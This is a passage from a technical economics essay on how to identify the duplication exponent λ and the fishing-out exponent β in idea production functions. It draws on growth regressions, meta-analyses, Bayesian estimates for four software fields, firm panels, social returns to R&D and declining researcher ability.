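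Under steady growth, independent luck averages out as effort expands. The equations imply that each doubling of effort divides the size of the fluctuations in the growth rate by 2^(λ/2). If effort rises twenty-fold, the fluctuations shrink to 22 per cent of their original size when λ is 1, but only to 69 per cent when λ is 0.25. If luck is shared, the fluctuations do not shrink as effort rises.

An economist who assumes independent luck can therefore estimate λ even from perfectly steady average growth, by checking whether the fluctuations became smaller. If they did not, the estimate will be low. This does not solve the identification problem, because all the information comes from the assumption about luck. The method would be particularly risky with productivity data, because many of the fluctuations come from business cycles and have little to do with luck in laboratories.

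For both case studies, Erdil and colleagues chose a third model, in which the expected growth rate also determines the scale of the noise. For productivity, the variance of growth is proportional to its expected rate, so when expected growth halves, the fluctuations shrink by 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under shared luck. They report that even the choice between independent and shared luck substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r, and they find no strong theoretical reason to prefer one model. The standard errors in the table are calculated on the assumption that the chosen model is correct, so they leave out this source of uncertainty. Refitting the data under several noise models would give a better idea of how reliable an estimate is.

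### What tests of growth theories estimate

Growth economists have run many regressions on similar data, usually to test whether β is positive, as in Jones's "semi-endogenous" theory, or zero, as in the product-variety theory described earlier, which they call "Schumpeterian". Herzer's *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (2020) reviews 17 such studies. Some of their methods estimate only r and others estimate both exponents, so a result can favour one theory without providing a usable λ.

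Cointegration tests estimate the ratio r. Ha and Howitt tested for a long-run relation between research and American productivity. Their coefficients implied an r of 0.37 with American research workers as the input and 0.64 with research spending adjusted for productivity. With research workers in five leading economies, r was negative, which they attribute to estimating a long-run relation that does not exist. An ordinary regression on the same five-country series gave an r of 0.263.

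*Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Madsen, 2008) combines the two theories in one regression. As Herzer presents it, productivity growth depends on research intensity (research relative to the size of the economy) and on the growth rate of research. The coefficient on the log of intensity is λ if Schumpeterian theory is right, and the coefficient on research growth is r if semi-endogenous theory is right. Neither case gives both λ and a positive β.

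The regression also assumes that productivity growth has settled at its long-run rate. With American growth rates and λ at 0.5, the half-life of the adjustment is about 27 years. In annual data, an extra percentage point of research growth would have almost no effect on productivity growth in the same year, even in an economy that followed Jones's equation exactly, so a coefficient near zero would be weak evidence against his theory.

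*Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023) tested a general model on American data from 1953 to 2018. The evidence went against the fully endogenous version, in which β is zero, and pointed consistently to fishing out. The test relies on a long-run relation between productivity, research intensity and employment, which Kruse-Andersen describes in an earlier working paper. In Herzer's general version of such a relation, the coefficient on research intensity is r and the coefficient on employment is r times a product-variety factor, so λ and β do not appear separately.

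Other studies of similar data disagree even about whether β is positive. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R&D growth models with regional implications*, used American data for 1960 to 2007 and favoured the Schumpeterian model. Herzer's tests, on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, favoured the semi-endogenous model.

Ha and Howitt also tried to estimate the exponents separately, by fitting simulated productivity paths to the American series for 1953 to 2000 and allowing λ to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best fit had a λ of 1 and a β of 5.9. When they required the path to match actual productivity in the first and last years, the best fit had a λ of 0.07 and a β of about zero. When they instead fixed r at 0.263 and dropped that requirement, they got a λ of 1 and a β of 3.8. The error was then 4.63, compared with 4.67 for a constant growth rate that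 gave research no role. The estimates jump from one end of the permitted range to the other while the fit hardly changes, as one would expect from a ridge. Ha and Howitt add that the equation cannot reproduce the pattern of growth in this period. With the growth of research declining, it can produce productivity growth that falls or that rises and then falls, but actual growth fell and then rose.

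Studies that measure new ideas by patents often report λ and φ separately. They regress the flow of new patents on research effort and the accumulated stock of patents. Herzer finds that their estimates of λ range from below 0.1 to above 1. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) shows a similar spread. For Abdih and Joutz, it lists a λ of 0.21 and a φ of 1.44, which implies a negative β, meaning that exponential growth would become easier as knowledge accumulates. For a single study of rich countries by Michael Porter and Scott Stern, it lists λ between 0.20 and 0.85 and φ between 0.02 and 1.19, depending on the specification.

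Part of the problem is that patents are a poor measure of knowledge. Herzer calculates that growth in the American patent stock between 1980 and 2014 should have raised output per worker by 4.3 per cent a year, but output per worker actually grew by 1.6 per cent a year. He also finds that only two of the studies using this type of regression tested all their variables for the shared trends that can make unrelated series look connected. Several of the studies he reviews estimate φ close to 1 and λ below 0.1, but steady growth alone can produce the same estimates in such a regression.

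## Fixing one parameter by assumption or from earlier studies

When a dataset constrains only r, an economist can take one exponent from elsewhere and calculate the other from β = λ/r. Many economists assume a value of λ. Others borrow an estimate from earlier studies, or start with a probability distribution for each exponent and use the data to narrow it. The data still determine the ratio, but the individual values of λ and β depend on the outside information, and errors in them may go unnoticed as long as growth stays steady.

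### Setting λ to 1

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their main results. Their estimate of β for the American economy was 3.4 in the 2017 working paper and 3.1 in the version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020, which corresponds to an r of 0.32. If r stays at 0.32, β changes in proportion to λ:

| λ | β | φ | Immediate rise in the growth rate if effort doubles | Years for growth to halve if effort stops growing |
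|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −2.1 | 100% | 23 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | −1.3 | 68% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | −0.55 | 41% | 46 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 15% | 114 |

The last column starts from growth of 1.41 per cent a year, the American average for 1948 to 2014. β is positive in every row, so exponential growth gets harder to sustain whatever the value of λ. But φ is positive when λ is below r, so fishing out outweighs the help from old ideas only if λ is above 0.32.

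Bloom and colleagues choose λ = 1 mainly because their wage-based measure of effort already corrects for falling talent. Erdil and colleagues doubt that the correction is complete. They cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one even after this adjustment. If so, measured effort has grown faster than true effort, and the λ that applies to measured effort is below 1.

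The convention of setting λ to 1 allows for duplication. Bloom and colleagues cite a model by Joseph Zeira in which patent races and duplication occur even with λ at 1. λ depends on whether the wasted share of research rises as a field expands. If half of all projects repeat someone else's work however many researchers there are, doubling the researchers still doubles the discoveries. A count of simultaneous discoveries is therefore little help in estimating λ unless it covers periods or fields with different amounts of research.

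They also argue that λ affects how much research productivity fell, but not whether it fell. To check, they repeated their calculations with λ at 0.75, defining research productivity as the growth rate divided by I^0.75. The annual decline shrank from 6.8 to 5.1 per cent for computer chips and from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent for the whole economy. Only one of their 21 series changed direction. Research productivity for all cancers, with publications as the input, went from falling by 0.6 per cent a year to rising by 0.4 per cent.

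The argument is nearly right, but it relies on steady output growth. With constant growth and rising effort, research productivity falls for any positive λ. If growth has been speeding up, research productivity rises when λ is low enough. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the growth of effort, which Bloom and colleagues call "an extreme adjustment", yet some published estimates of λ are far lower. The annual change in research productivity is a linear function of λ, so one can extend their two sets of results to λ = 0.2. At that value, research productivity still falls in 16 of the 21 series. It rises in the other five: both measures for cotton, both measures for all cancers, and the number of new drugs approved.

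Slowing growth causes the opposite problem for the table above, which keeps r fixed. In the working paper's figures for the US economy, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s if λ is 1. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower productivity growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, which does not depend on λ. At λ = 0.2, adjusting only the effort factor for λ gives a β of about 1.0 instead of the table's 0.62, so φ is close to zero.

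An economist who is confident about λ can avoid this approximation. Erdil and colleagues show that, with λ known, three measurements of A and a record of effort between them determine β, whether or not growth is steady:

((A₂/A₀)^β − 1) ÷ ((A₁/A₀)^β − 1) = (total of I^λ from date 0 to date 2) ÷ (total of I^λ from date 0 to date 1)

Suppose effort is constant for ten years, doubles overnight, then stays constant for another ten. Technology rises from 1 to 2 in the first decade and from 2 to 3 in the second. The right-hand side is then 1 + 2^λ, so β is 2.4 if λ is 1, 1.7 if λ is 0.5 and 1.3 if λ is 0.2. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.2 only about halves β here. This is because growth slowed even though effort doubled, and explaining that requires a good deal of fishing out at any λ.

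Fixing λ makes β as precise as r, and so about twice as precise as in the joint fit to American productivity, but β then also absorbs any error in the measure of effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried two other ways of converting spending into researchers. The first added one percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowered the economy-wide β from 3.1 to 2.5. This was a rough correction because the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college, in which case graduates' wages understate how much the price of a researcher of given ability has risen. The second used GDP per person in place of the wage and gave a β of 2.6. Lowering λ from 1 to about 0.8 would have lowered β as much as the first change did.

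A wrong λ can be detected when the growth rate of effort changes, because the estimate of β then changes too. For any assumed λ, the estimate of β is λ times the growth rate of effort, plus the rate at which growth is slowing, all divided by the growth rate of technology. Suppose λ and β are both really 0.5, and effort growth rises from 10 to 20 per cent a year. An economist who assumes λ = 1 would estimate β at 1.0 before the change, 1.5 just after it and 1.0 once growth has settled. One who assumes λ = 0.25 would get 0.25, then zero, then 0.25. Only the correct λ gives the same β throughout. If β is estimated separately for each period and jumps whenever the growth of effort rises, the assumed λ is probably too high. American productivity data are too noisy for this check to be very useful, but it could work in a field where effort has changed abruptly.

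### Matching the units

Before borrowing an exponent from another study, an economist has to make sure that it refers to the same quantities. Suppose one study measures technology by A and another by B = A^k. B grows k times as fast as A, so

growth rate of B = kθ × I^λ × A^(−β) = kθ × I^λ × B^(−β/k)

The change divides β by k, multiplies r by k and leaves λ alone, as in the earlier example of squaring A.

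Changing the measure of input changes λ but not β. Suppose effective research is I = N^m, where N is a head count. Then I^λ equals N^(mλ), so the exponent on head count is mλ. If 1 per cent more people bring only 0.8 per cent more effective research, because recruits are less able, a λ of 1 for effective research becomes 0.8 for the head count. A study can therefore borrow λ only from work that uses the same measure of input, and β only from work that uses the same measure of technology. To borrow r, both measures must match.

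Both effects appear in the online appendix. With the one-point wage correction, Bloom and colleagues get a β of 0.2 for the density of transistors on chips but 0.3 for the total factor productivity of the semiconductor industry. The formula predicts a larger β for the second measure because that measure grows more slowly.

For American agriculture, with the same correction, β is 1.6 if research is measured by American spending and 2.7 if it is measured by worldwide spending. Technology is agricultural productivity in both cases, so if one spending series were a power of the other, β should have stayed the same and λ should have changed. Because λ is fixed at 1 in both calculations, the difference appears in β instead. The periods also differ (1970 to 2007 and 1980 to 2010), but λ = 1 is unlikely to be right for both measures.

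The φ notation makes such mistakes easier. Since β = 1 − φ, switching from A to A^k turns φ into 1 − (1 − φ)/k. A φ of 0.9 becomes 0.8 if k is 0.5, and zero if k is 0.1. Switching measures can change the size of φ and even its sign, but not whether it is above or below 1, so a finding that exponential growth gets harder carries over from one measure to another.

### Averages from earlier studies

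Two meta-analyses summarise published estimates, one for each exponent. Each treats the published coefficients as observations, averages them, and then uses a regression to find which features of a study go with higher or lower values. The coefficients come from regressions of new knowledge, often measured by patents, on research effort and existing knowledge. The underlying data cover countries, regions and industries, so they contain differences in research effort that a single national series lacks.

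Sequeira and Neves (2018), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, found an average λ of about 0.2, which implies that doubling research resources would raise the output of new knowledge by only 15 per cent. They also found some evidence of publication bias. This is usually a preference among journals or authors for positive and statistically significant coefficients, which makes a published average too high.

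Other features of their results suggest that 0.2 may be too low. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research resources by labour and lower in those that use population. Population is a noisy measure of the number of researchers, which would bias λ downwards. Studies that use instrumental variables, which can correct for such noise, also report higher values. So do studies that include international linkages, which is harder to explain. Foreign research tends to rise along with domestic research, so leaving it out would normally make the domestic coefficient too large. However, studies confined to rich countries, for which economists most often want an estimate, report lower values.

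For the other exponent, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) found an average φ below but close to 1. This implies that each discovery makes later ones considerably easier, almost enough to sustain exponential growth with a fixed number of researchers. The average tends to be lower in studies of rich economies, studies of regions, and studies that measure the pool of knowledge by something other than the patent stock. An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), had an upper confidence bound above 1 and found lower values in studies that used instrumental variables. Because a φ above 1 means a negative β, that version left even the sign of β uncertain.

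If the two averages are combined, the result depends almost entirely on the exact value of "close to 1". With λ at 0.2, a φ of 0.8 gives an r of 1, a φ of 0.9 gives 2, and a φ of 0.95 gives 4. American research input grew by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, which at these values of r would eventually sustain productivity growth of about 5, 10 and 21 per cent a year. Actual growth averaged 1.41 per cent, so the pair cannot describe American productivity, at least not without a change of units.

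If productivity rises by only 0.16 per cent when the patent stock rises by 1 per cent, a φ of 0.9 for patents (a β of 0.1) becomes a β of about 0.62 for productivity. With λ at 0.2, the ratio of λ to β is then the familiar 0.32. But r for patents would still be 2, so the patent stock would have to grow twice as fast as research effort, or roughly 10 per cent a year in the American case. Anyone who wants to combine the averages in this way should first check that growth rate against patent records.

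Averaging λ and φ separately across studies can also give a misleading r. For example, if one study finds λ = 0.3 and φ = 0.4, r is 0.5. If another finds λ = 0.1 and φ = 1.2, β is negative and steady growth is impossible. The averages, λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, give an r of 1, which neither study supports. Economists who want an average r should calculate it within each study before averaging, and leave out or report separately the studies in which β is not positive.

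Pooling cannot remove an error that many of the studies share, either. Steady growth alone can produce a φ near 1 and a λ near zero in studies of this kind, and the two averages are not far from that pattern. Some of the studies use enough variation between countries or regions to avoid the problem, but it may still have affected both averages. Patent data add another distortion because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Such changes would weaken the measured link between patents and research.

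The average λ is still useful because it shows that λ = 1 is far from the centre of the published estimates. An economist could reasonably import it on its own, with a wide margin of error, and use local data for r. For the American economy this gives the last row of the table above, or a β nearer 1.0 after allowing for the slowdown. Importing φ is riskier because, for a given λ, r is inversely proportional to 1 − φ, so a small error in a φ close to 1 produces a large error in r. If λ or φ comes from the wrong kind of data, the first sign will usually be an implied growth rate far from the actual one, as it was here. But that check requires values for both exponents. If only λ is imported, even a badly wrong value will pass, because β adjusts to match.

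### Prior distributions and four software fields

An economist can describe the plausible values with a probability distribution, called a prior, instead of committing to one value, and then use Bayes' rule to update the prior with whatever data exist. Erdil and colleagues did this for four areas of software research for which they had a single average rate of progress and a count of researchers. The areas were computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (finding the best plan subject to linear constraints).

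One observation cannot determine the model's four unknowns, so maximum likelihood has no unique answer. The priors for λ and β were separate half-Cauchy distributions, which cover only positive numbers and have a very long upper tail. Each had a median of 1 and put 90 per cent of the probability between 0.078 and 12.7. The resulting prior for r also had a median of 1, with a 90 per cent range from 0.027 to 37.5.

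They measured research input by counting the distinct authors of papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. The table gives the medians after updating, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | λ | β | r | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 0.99 (0.22–4.05) | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
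| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) | 1.02 (0.21–3.91) | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 2.14 (0.39–11.31) | 0.65 (0.14–2.89) | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) | 1.29 (0.25–4.95) | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

In computer vision, the top of the prior range for r was about 1,400 times the bottom, and one observation reduced this ratio to 3. The ratio for λ fell from about 160 to 21, and the ratio for β fell to 18. The range for r can be so much narrower only because λ and β are now positively correlated. A λ of 6.02 and a β of 0.22 each lie within their own ranges, but together they would give an r of 27, which is extremely unlikely after the update. A forecaster who uses these results should therefore draw λ and β in pairs, because drawing each from its own range would lose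 most of the information from the observation.

Even the modest narrowing of λ and β contains almost no separate information about them. Suppose that an economist learned the exact value of r and nothing else. With the half-Cauchy priors, the probability density of β would then be proportional to

β ÷ ((1 + β²)(1 + r²β²))

This distribution has a median of 1/√r, and the median of λ is √r. For an r of 1.44, λ has a median of 1.20 and a 90 per cent range of 0.27 to 5.3, while β has a median of 0.83 and a 90 per cent range of 0.19 to 3.7. These are close to the results for computer vision. The ranges shrink because a very large λ would need a very large β to match the ratio, and the priors make it unlikely that both are large.

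The differences between fields have the same explanation. The four fields come in the same order by median λ as by r. SAT solvers have the highest of both, so their high λ need not mean that researchers there gain more from one another's company than researchers elsewhere. Under a half-Cauchy prior for λ with a median of 0.2, matching the average in the meta-analysis, the same evidence with r known to be 1.44 would give a median of 0.54 for λ instead of 1.20, and 0.37 for β instead of 0.83.

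The estimates of r also depend on the prior, though less visibly. Erdil and colleagues had to choose a typical initial rate of progress for each field, and they set it at r times the growth rate of the number of authors so that steady growth would be the usual outcome under the prior. They report that this choice matters a good deal, because when actual progress is much slower than the typical rate, the update lowers r to account for part of the shortfall. The medians are close to the simple ratio of growth rates in the two fast-growing fields and somewhat below it in the others. If the four fields were as far from steady growth as Stockfish was, a prior that favours steady growth could make r much too high, and a single average rate of progress would not reveal the error.

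The inputs to the calculation are also rough. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues combined a statement by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency. Progress has been much faster than this on some SAT problems and much slower on others. The author counts depend on which OpenAlex subject labels are treated as relevant, and there was too little data to compare alternatives. Erdil and colleagues warn that the ranges in the table assume that the model and the measures are right. They still prefer this method to dividing growth rates, which needs the same assumptions and doesn't indicate uncertainty.

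They recommend wide priors partly to avoid counting evidence twice. An economist who has seen that computer vision advances quickly might choose a prior with a high r, and then update it on data showing the same rapid progress. Evidence from elsewhere, such as the meta-analyses or the effects of a sudden change in research funding, can go into the prior as long as it does not include the data used for updating. The simplest test of how much the data contributed is to repeat the calculation with a different prior. In the four software fields, λ would shift with the prior, while r would change much less.

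A further observation would be more informative after a change in research effort. In computer vision, efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 92 per cent a year, while the number of authors grew at about 64 per cent. If the number of authors stopped rising, the growth rate of efficiency would take 1/(β × 0.92) years to halve. That is about three months with β at the top of its range and nearly five years with β at the bottom.

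## Estimating duplication from differences in research effort

A national time series has only one value of research effort per year, and the stock of knowledge, A, usually rises along with it, so their effects are hard to separate. Economists can avoid this problem by comparing firms that do different amounts of research in the same year. If one drug company doubles its research staff while another keeps its staff constant, both can read the same journals and buy the same instruments. A is therefore the same for both and cannot explain why one company's output changed relative to the other's.

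### Comparing firms that share a stock of knowledge

The usual regression uses panel data, which follow many firms over several years:

log(new ideas from firm i in year t) = μᵢ + τₜ + λ log Iᵢₜ + noise

The firm effect, μᵢ, allows some firms to be permanently better at research than others. The year effect, τₜ, is the same for every firm in a given year. In Jones's notation, the shared stock of knowledge adds φ log A to every firm's log output, and the year effect absorbs this term along with any change in θ. If the economist first divides output by A, the year effect absorbs −β log A instead, and the estimate of λ stays the same. The economist therefore doesn't need to measure A to estimate λ. But the regression cannot estimate β, which still has to come from the ratio r.

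Suppose two firms each produce 10 ideas in the first year. In the second year, good ideas become harder to find for both firms, and one of them increases its effort by half. The expanding firm produces 11 ideas and the other produces 9. The year effect accounts for the second firm's fall from 10 to 9. The expanding firm's output rose by 22 per cent relative to the other firm's, so λ is log 1.22 / log 1.5, or about 0.5.

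Panels can give much more precise estimates than national series because firms expand and contract at different times. If log effort typically differs by 0.4 from what the firm and year effects predict, and the noise in log output is typically 0.5, a thousand independent observations would give λ a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.82 in the joint fit to American productivity.

This works only if the stock of knowledge is shared. Chip designers and crop breeders mostly build on different discoveries, so a panel of industries has a separate A for each industry, and a common year effect cannot absorb them all. If every industry is in steady growth, an industry whose effort rises faster than the others' keeps growing at its old rate, because its own A also rises faster. The regression would then give an estimate of zero for λ, whatever its true value.

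Even a large shock to research effort gives a good estimate of λ only briefly. In the earlier example with λ at 0.9 and β at 0.75, effort doubled and growth jumped from 24 to 45 per cent, then fell back to 30 per cent within five years. Comparing this field with an otherwise identical one that had no doubling would give an estimate for λ of 0.9 immediately after the doubling, but only 0.3 five years later. Comparisons between fields should therefore use a short period after the shock, or include each field's A in the regression.

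### Tax credits and defence budgets

Firms do more research when they expect it to succeed, which makes the estimate of λ too high. Estimating λ from a panel therefore requires an instrument, as it did with the Stockfish data. One candidate is a tax credit that makes research cheaper in some states but not others. If the credit raises research by 10 per cent and patents by 6 per cent, the estimate of λ is 0.6.

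The estimate is valid only if the credit affects patents solely through research and the extra spending is real research. If firms relabelled some ordinary engineering as research to claim the credit, and true research rose by only 7 per cent, λ would be about 0.86. Higher salaries cause a similar problem. When many firms in one state compete for the same scientists, part of the new money raises pay instead of the number of scientists, so the elasticity with respect to spending will be lower than the elasticity with respect to people.

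Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used changes in federal and state tax incentives as instruments in a panel of American firms. For each firm, they measured its own research and two weighted measures of other firms' research, one weighted by how similar their technologies were and the other by how much their product markets overlapped. They found that firms gain more from the research of technologically similar firms than they lose to competitors, and that the return on research to society is at least twice the return to the firm that pays for it.

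This is good evidence that firms learn from one another, but it does not estimate λ for the whole economy. The effect of other firms' research combines duplication, which lowers λ, with the use of their discoveries, which raises φ. A positive total shows that the second effect is larger, but duplication could still be severe.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence research budgets to estimate how government-funded research affects companies' own research spending. Governments often change these budgets for military reasons that have little to do with an industry's scientific prospects. In data on industries in OECD countries and firms in France, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by roughly 5 per cent. Employment of researchers also rose, so higher pay does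 not explain the whole increase in spending. The resulting elasticity of about 0.5 relates government-funded research to company-funded research, so it is not an estimate of λ, which relates research to progress.

They also found that the additional private research raised productivity. To get λ from such a result, an economist has to convert the effect of an extra dollar of research into the effect of an extra per cent, which requires knowing the initial amount of research.

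### One firm's elasticity and the whole field's

Even a perfect instrument for one firm's research measures what happens when that firm expands its research and its rivals do not. This estimate largely misses duplication between firms, because the expanding firm may take discoveries that its rivals would have made.

Suppose two firms spend a year on the same 100 problems. Each has a 50 per cent chance of solving any given problem, and only the first to solve it gets a patent. Doubling a firm's effort doubles its chance of solving an open problem on any given day.

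| | Firm A's patents | Firm B's patents | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original effort | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| A doubles its effort | 58.3 | 29.2 | 87.5 |
| Both double their effort | 46.9 | 46.9 | 93.8 |

When both firms double their effort, the number of solved problems rises by 25 per cent, so λ for the field is log 1.25 / log 2, or 0.32. When only A doubles its effort, its patents rise by 56 per cent, which implies a λ of 0.64. More than a third of A's additional patents would otherwise have gone to B.

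Adding year effects makes the estimate worse. B's patents fall by 22 per cent when A expands, and the year effect absorbs this fall as if ideas had become harder to find for both firms. A has twice as many patents as B after doubling its effort, so the panel regression estimates λ at exactly 1. In this kind of race, each firm's share of the patents equals its share of the effort, so the estimate would be 1 no matter how much the firms duplicated each other's work.

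An economist can correct for this by including rivals' effort in the regression. In the example, the coefficients would be 0.64 on A's own effort and −0.32 on B's, and their sum is λ for the field. But if every firm faces the same rivals, the year effect absorbs their effort too. The correction therefore needs firms with different sets of rivals, which weighting by technology and product market provides.

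Borrowing can bias the estimate in the other direction. If A publishes a method and B uses it in the same year, part of the gain from A's research appears in B's output, and the elasticity estimated for A is too low. Data on whole fields include both duplication and borrowing, but there are far fewer fields than firms, and shocks that affect an entire field are rare. The meta-analytic average of 0.2 mixes estimates from several of these levels, which capture different amounts of duplication.

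Patent records are not enough to measure duplication, because the loser of a race often has nothing to patent. *The Social Value of Science and Innovation Investments and Sources of Breakthroughs*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that references between papers and patents give an incomplete picture of spillovers, including harmful ones such as duplication. It adds that studies using such detailed records do not compare the overall benefits and costs of research.

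### The social return as a second equation

An overall return to research would provide a second equation for λ and β. Economists have for decades estimated the social return, which includes gains to people other than the firm that pays for the research. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, reported published rates of return from 30 per cent to more than 100 per cent a year and worked out how these rates relate to the parameters of a growth model.

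Let I be inflation-adjusted research spending and s its share of national income. Let A measure technology, scaled so that a 1 per cent increase in A raises output by 1 per cent. To derive the relation, suppose society spends one extra dollar on research this year, then cuts research next year by just enough to return technology to its original path.

Research spending is s times national income and raises annual output by g times national income, so the average dollar of research adds g/s dollars to annual output. A 1 per cent rise in research raises growth by λ per cent, so an additional dollar adds λ times the average, or λg/s.

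The rest of the return comes from how much research society can cancel next year. The extra technology makes next year's research easier or harder, which contributes φg to the return. The cost of producing a given amount of technology also changes. Under steady growth, research spending rises at g_I and the annual amount of new technology rises at g, so this cost rises at g_I − g. Since β is 1 − φ, adding the parts gives

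social return = λg/s + g_I − βg

Steady growth also requires βg = λg_I, so

social return = λg/s + (1 − λ)g_I

λ appears in this equation without being divided by β, so the equation can be used to distinguish the two, which growth rates alone do not allow. This works because λ is approximately the return on an additional dollar divided by the return on the average dollar. When growth is constant, the average return can be calculated from g and s, so only the return on an additional dollar has to be estimated.

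Suppose technology grows at 1.41 per cent a year, as American productivity did between 1948 and 2014, and research spending grows at 4 per cent. The steady-growth r is then 0.35. The table gives λ for three social returns and two possible research shares.

| Social return | λ if research is 2.5% of income | λ if research is 5% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 1.90 |
| 100% | 1.83 | 3.97 |

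The published range of returns therefore implies almost every plausible value of λ and some implausible ones. The estimate of λ is just as sensitive to the research share, s. A narrow definition of research counts laboratories that report formal research, while a broader one adds software, design and work in firms that report no formal research. Doubling the measured share roughly doubles λ. The calculation also attributes all growth in technology to the research that s measures. If half of that growth came from other sources, such as workers learning on the job, λ would again roughly double.

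The estimates of the return have a more basic weakness as independent evidence. Many come from regressions of productivity growth on research spending as a share of output. In the idea production function, the coefficient in such a regression is approximately λg/s, so solving for λ only rescales a panel estimate. If the regression missed duplication between firms, or if firms increased research because productivity was already rising, the estimate of λ will be wrong for the same reason.

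Jones and Williams showed that the regression coefficients are a lower bound on the social return. One reason, from the equation above, is that the coefficient leaves out (1 − λ)g_I, which is positive when λ is below 1. With λ at 0.5 and research growing at 4 per cent, however, this term adds only 2 percentage points to a return of about 30 per cent.

Their policy conclusion depends less on λ. The published version, *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams 1998), concludes that the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level. If λ is 1, the long-run return is inversely proportional to the research share, so quadrupling the share would reduce a 30 per cent return to 7.5 per cent. If λ is 0.5 and research grows at 4 per cent, the same increase would reduce it only to 9 per cent, so the best share would be even higher. A government could therefore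 decide that it spends too little on research without knowing λ, but it could not predict how quickly extra spending would produce results.

### When new researchers are less able

When economists measure research effort by counting researchers, a fall in average ability can look like duplication. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimated that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, while the number of researchers rose more than sixfold.

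If researchers were on average half as able, a sixfold increase in their number was only about a threefold increase in effective research. A λ of 1 for effective research would then look like a λ of about 0.63 for the number of researchers.

Ekerdt and Wu argue that declining researcher ability and duplication must be kept apart because they have different long-run consequences. Average ability falls when research employs a larger share of the workforce, because the field has to recruit people it would previously have passed over. If the population doubles and the share stays the same, there are twice as many able people to recruit and average ability need not change. Duplication depends on the number of researchers, so it continues to reduce the gain from each additional researcher as the population grows.

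They use earnings to separate duplication from the lower ability of added researchers. In their model, people first decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other work based on what they can earn and how much they like each job. Expanding the research sector brings in less able people, so researchers' earnings should become more spread out. Duplication alone would not widen the spread, because it reduces the value of everyone's research together.

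The data matched this prediction. Researchers rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of the American labour force, and the variance of their log earnings rose by 0.21. Ekerdt and Wu also used a survey that followed graduates from 2013 to 2015 to compare people who changed jobs with people who stayed. Researchers who moved to or from other work earned about 6 per cent less than those who remained in research. People who moved between research and other graduate jobs earned about 17 per cent more than those who stayed outside research. If people who change jobs are close to the margin between the two careers, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.

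Nearly all of the estimated decline came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which on its own would have raised researchers' average ability slightly.

Dividing research spending by graduates' wages may not correct for falling ability. Suppose there are 100 researchers, each paid $100,000. Later there are 300, half as able on average and paid $50,000 each. Spending has risen from $10 million to $15 million. Dividing it by what a researcher of the original ability would earn gives the correct number of effective researchers, 150. But if the average graduate has also become half as able, dividing by the average graduate's wage gives 300, which is just the head count. Ekerdt and Wu make this objection to the measure that Bloom and colleagues used.

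With λ set at 1 and productivity growth at 1.5 per cent, adjusting for ability raises φ from −0.72 to 0.07, lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93, and raises r from 0.58 to 1.08. If the labour force grows by 1 per cent a year, predicted long-run growth of income per person rises from about 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. These figures assume that the number of researchers grew by 2.6 per cent a year. A sixfold rise over 57 years would require growth of 3.1 per cent a year, and φ would then rise from about −1.1 to −0.3. The adjustment is large in both cases, but whether φ becomes positive depends on which growth rate is used for researchers.

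A 2026 supplement to the paper, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu 2026), extended the data to 2021 and estimated the fall in ability at 52.6 per cent. It also reported evidence from aptitude test scores, which doesn't depend on earnings. Scientists and engineers among Americans first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied scores than those among Americans first surveyed in 1979. Other workers' scores showed no such change.

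The supplement also compared inventors whose patents were granted in the same year, which, like the year effects described earlier, removes the effect of a changing stock of knowledge. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s produced patents with about 43 per cent fewer total citations than those who started in the 1980s. Because the earlier inventors had been working for longer, Ekerdt and Wu limited the comparison to each inventor's first ten years. They caution that experience could still explain part of the gap if the returns to experience are declining, for example because inventors now have more existing knowledge to master.

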